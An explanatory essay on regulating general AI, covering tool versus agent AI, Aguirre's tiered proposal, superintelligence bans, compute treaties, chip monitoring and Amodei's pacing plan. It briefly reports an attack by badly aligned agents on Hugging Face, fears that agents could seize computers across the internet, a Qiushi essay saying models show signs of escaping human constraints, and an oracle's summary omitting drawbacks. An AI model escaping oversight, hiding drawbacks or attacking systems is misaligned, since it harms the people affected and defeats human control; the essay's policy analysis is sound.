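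Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he classed such machines as "planning Oracles". Someone has to check an oracle's advice, and that can be hard. A driver can check a route on a map in seconds, but a plan for stopping an epidemic might have thousands of steps, and the program has to select which consequences to mention. Branwen credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the summary might omit a drawback people would care about. People also check less carefully as they come to trust a tool.

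Branwen's main objection is that tools will not stay tools, because a person who must approve every step slows the work down. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and the software's share becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

When h is one half, the job can never run more than twice as fast, however good the software becomes. A company that removes the person escapes this limit, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of the human player's mistakes.

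He also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect and how long to think about a problem can learn more than one that waits for questions. And since an agent can always refrain from acting, it can do whatever a tool can.

The market has largely developed as Branwen expected, and AI companies now sell agents that write software and operate computers. But he accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow this shift. If companies will not hold back voluntarily, that is a reason to consider a law requiring them to.

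K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought nobody needed a single general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a task such as translation or design. AI can increasingly do the tasks involved in developing new services, and a collection that could produce any missing service would have the abilities people expect from AGI. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

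Drexler thought a service could have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. A good translator, for example, needs to know a great deal about the world, but its job is only to translate. He also warned that services could help bad actors or speed up the development of dangerous agents. His forecast was about half right. Companies do sell AI as a service, and AI does a growing share of AI research. But most of these services run on a few general models, which customers can turn into agents by connecting them to other software.

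### The combination Aguirre would restrict

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, by which he means skill at cognitive tasks. He would regulate AI in five tiers. The upper tiers depend on a "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

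| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold or a self-driving car | No requirements | Depends on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and a permanent off-switch |
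| 4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition in the top tier would last until countries agreed to lift it. When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. The proposal limits speed because a system that runs faster can do more. By his figures, reaching the speed limit would take about 100,000 of the AI chips then in common use.

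New regulators take years to set up, so Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could qualify for ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, trained with little compute, or reliably controllable. Companies would have a financial reason to leave out at least one of the three properties.

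Aguirre's proposal does not restrict AI for generality alone. It puts GPT-4, which he counts as strong only in generality, in the same tier as AlphaFold. He thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". This approach accounts for the dangers of specialised biological models better than a rule that permits all narrow AI.

The plan's weak point, which Aguirre acknowledges, is that the three properties are hard to separate. Improving one tends to improve the others, and any very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. He therefore counts a system as autonomous if people could easily make it so. By that test, the leading models of late 2026 would probably belong in the third tier, although many customers use them only as chatbots. A law based on these tiers would require government approval before anyone trained successors to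 those models.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). An undated count by the institute gives 134,015 signatures. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be ..." and "strong public buy-in".

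The signatories don't agree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell is right if scientists can eventually meet the first condition, because the prohibition then works as a safety requirement. If they never can, it is a permanent ban.

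A legislature would have to decide what share of scientists counts as a consensus and how to measure public support, which it could easily misjudge. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want regulation and still want their own country to build superintelligence first.

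The press release defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Aguirre defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all such tasks at least as well as top experts. A system that outperformed everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would therefore be superintelligent by the press release's definition but would not be full AGI by Aguirre's.

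### AGI in bills and contracts

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. Like Aguirre's definition of AGI, the bill's definition of superintelligence combines several properties. The system can pursue broad goals for long periods without help, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and may be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. The bill's main duty depends on computing power rather than this definition. It applies to developers of "advanced" AI, which initially means any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to submit their systems to testing by the Department of Energy, or pay at least $1 million a day if they released them anyway. The department would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, possibly including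 nationalisation.

Congress included AGI in the defence act for 2026, seven years after leaving the term out of an earlier one. The act requires the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study how advanced AI, including AGI, might develop and affect the armed forces. The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. It doesn't need a precise definition of AGI because it has no power to forbid anything.

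A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended much more on the term. Microsoft's original rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. The board could therefore cut off the company's largest investor. Aguirre mentions reports of leaked documents in which the two companies defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. That threshold is easy to measure, but it doesn't specify what the AI must be able to do.

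In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would end once the panel confirmed AGI. Both companies had strong reasons to define AGI precisely, but in April 2026 they dropped that condition and agreed that the payments would run until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever OpenAI's technology could do. So when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, his statement had no effect on the contract.

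### What "super intelligence" meant in 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves". Trump also issued an executive order that renames AI "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026). The government's term may now cover even narrow systems, such as a program that reads X-rays, so anyone who drafts a ban on superintelligence in Washington will have to explain that they are using the word differently.

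The same ambiguity affects diplomacy. Axios reported that after a September summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Given how Trump uses the term, the dialogue could be about almost any kind of AI, so the announcement does not show that either government fears an AI that nobody can control.

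A November essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, expressed that fear much more clearly. It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not a policy, but it makes Chinese interest in a worldwide prohibition a little more plausible, and no such prohibition could work without China.

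### Banning something nobody can define

The history of the OpenAI contract supports the objection that governments cannot ban AGI because nobody can say what it is. Aguirre accepts that people will never all agree on whether general AI exists. He would therefore ban building systems above a fixed compute limit and leave regulators to judge those below it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) draft a treaty that needs no test for superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

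The treaty avoids the problem of definition by prohibiting far more than superintelligence. It would limit training compute to about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, whereas Aguirre would allow fifty times as much as GPT-4 used. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and that a limit set too high could lead to a disaster from which nobody recovers. That is a reason for caution, but governments would be giving up many harmless models to avoid a danger they could not measure.

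The treaty makes exceptions for safe, specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, but it would still need some definitions. The biological model Evo 2 used about twice as much compute as the treaty would allow, and officials would have to decide whether a successor was a safe medical tool or a risk.

### General models inside narrow products

If the law exempts narrow AI, companies have a reason to present general models as narrow ones. Users may still be able to reach such a model's other abilities, as the players of a fantasy game did with GPT-3. Aguirre would therefore limit his exemption to systems that developers specifically designed and trained for a fixed, quite limited set of tasks. A tax adviser built on a general model would not qualify, even if its maker described it as narrow.

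He would also count compute more strictly than current laws do. The total for a distilled model would include the computation that went into the larger model it learned from, so a small model distilled from a model at his limit would exceed that limit.

A strict test also excludes useful products that are better because they contain a general model. Aguirre expects developers to train some models on both general and specialist material, which might produce superhuman skill in one field supported by near-human general intelligence. Such a model could hardly count as narrow, so its developer would have to show that it was weak, passive or controllable.

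Developers would find it hard to show that a system is controllable. Aguirre wants them to state the probability of a failure and justify it, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. The best evidence would be a mathematical proof, for instance that people can always shut the system down. He concedes that such proofs are now possible only for quite short programs and simple properties. Until they are possible for large models, companies would probably rely on showing that a system is passive, which is difficult when a customer can connect it to a browser.

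### Catching a secret project

A ban on general AI would be hard to enforce by searching for software, because a company can copy software across a border in seconds and no inspector could search every computer. Proponents of a ban reply that inspectors can look for chips instead. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and Aguirre points out that a single firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to etch them.

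Chips could also be used to help verify their location. A monitoring station would send a chip a message, and the chip would return it with a digital signature. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

Scher and colleagues doubt that such features would be enough, because many existing chips lack them and an owner could refuse to install an update. They want intelligence agencies and police to find existing chips. Under their proposal, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some universities and small companies as well as the big laboratories.

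Better algorithms would undermine these limits, as they do existing compute thresholds. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, so an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, less than the treaty's threshold for monitoring. They would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. Governments would check on the researchers, perhaps tens of thousands of people, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the limits last.

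Monitoring large data centres seems feasible if the United States and China both want it. Policing ideas is much harder and will become harder still as AI does more of the research, because inspectors will learn less by tracking human experts. The treaty would also give governments new surveillance powers. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers, but think a race to superintelligence could leave ten people or fewer in control of the most powerful technology.

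### What the world would give up

Aguirre argues that specialised tools and limited general models could supply nearly all of AGI's benefits. He writes that the world already has nuclear physicists, so it does not need an AI one, and that better tools would let the existing ones achieve more. AlphaFold is good evidence for this, though OpenAI's o3, a general model that outscored expert virologists, is evidence against it. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He would accept the delay because people can always build AGI later, but may not be able to undo it.

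The delay is irreversible, however, for someone who dies in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The disagreement depends largely on how much delaying AGI would lower the chance of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AGI could prevent a tenth of these deaths and that tools could prevent none of them, so that each year of delay means six million more deaths. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of today's eight billion people on average, which would justify waiting about thirteen years. If it lowered the chance by a hundredth of a point, it would justify waiting only about seven weeks. Counting future generations would strengthen the case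 for waiting, as would assuming that tools could provide some of the cures.

### Pacing instead of prohibition

Amodei wants to slow AI development without banning any kind of system. In his September essay, he gave two reasons: AI's growing role in building its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

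He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

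In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can make it safe.

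Such a wait could slow development considerably. A developer that needs four months to build each generation of models can build nine generations in three years. If it also had to wait three months between generations, it could build about five. The effect would be smaller if the developer could use the wait to prepare the next model by other means.

Pacing avoids some of the problems of a ban. Officials would not have to decide whether a model is AGI, companies would gain nothing by calling a model narrow, and the benefits would be delayed rather than lost. But someone would have to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last, and evaluators inside willing companies would learn nothing about a secret project elsewhere. Amodei also has a commercial interest in rules that let leading companies continue, and he acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for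 its own advantage.

Amodei's September essay did not satisfy everyone who wanted AI development to slow down. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports that lawmakers responded by calling for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. The disagreement is largely about what extra time could achieve. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

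Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might be too short, and that it may have to last decades. They want it to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use that system as well as how developers train new ones. Aguirre compares a person trying to control a superintelligence to a fern trying to run General Motors. He doubts that time alone would make a superintelligence controllable if it were built by present methods.

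The two approaches also place the burden of proof differently. Under the Statement's conditions, nobody could develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Under Amodei's plan, developers could continue at a slower pace unless an evaluator or an official found a reason to stop them.
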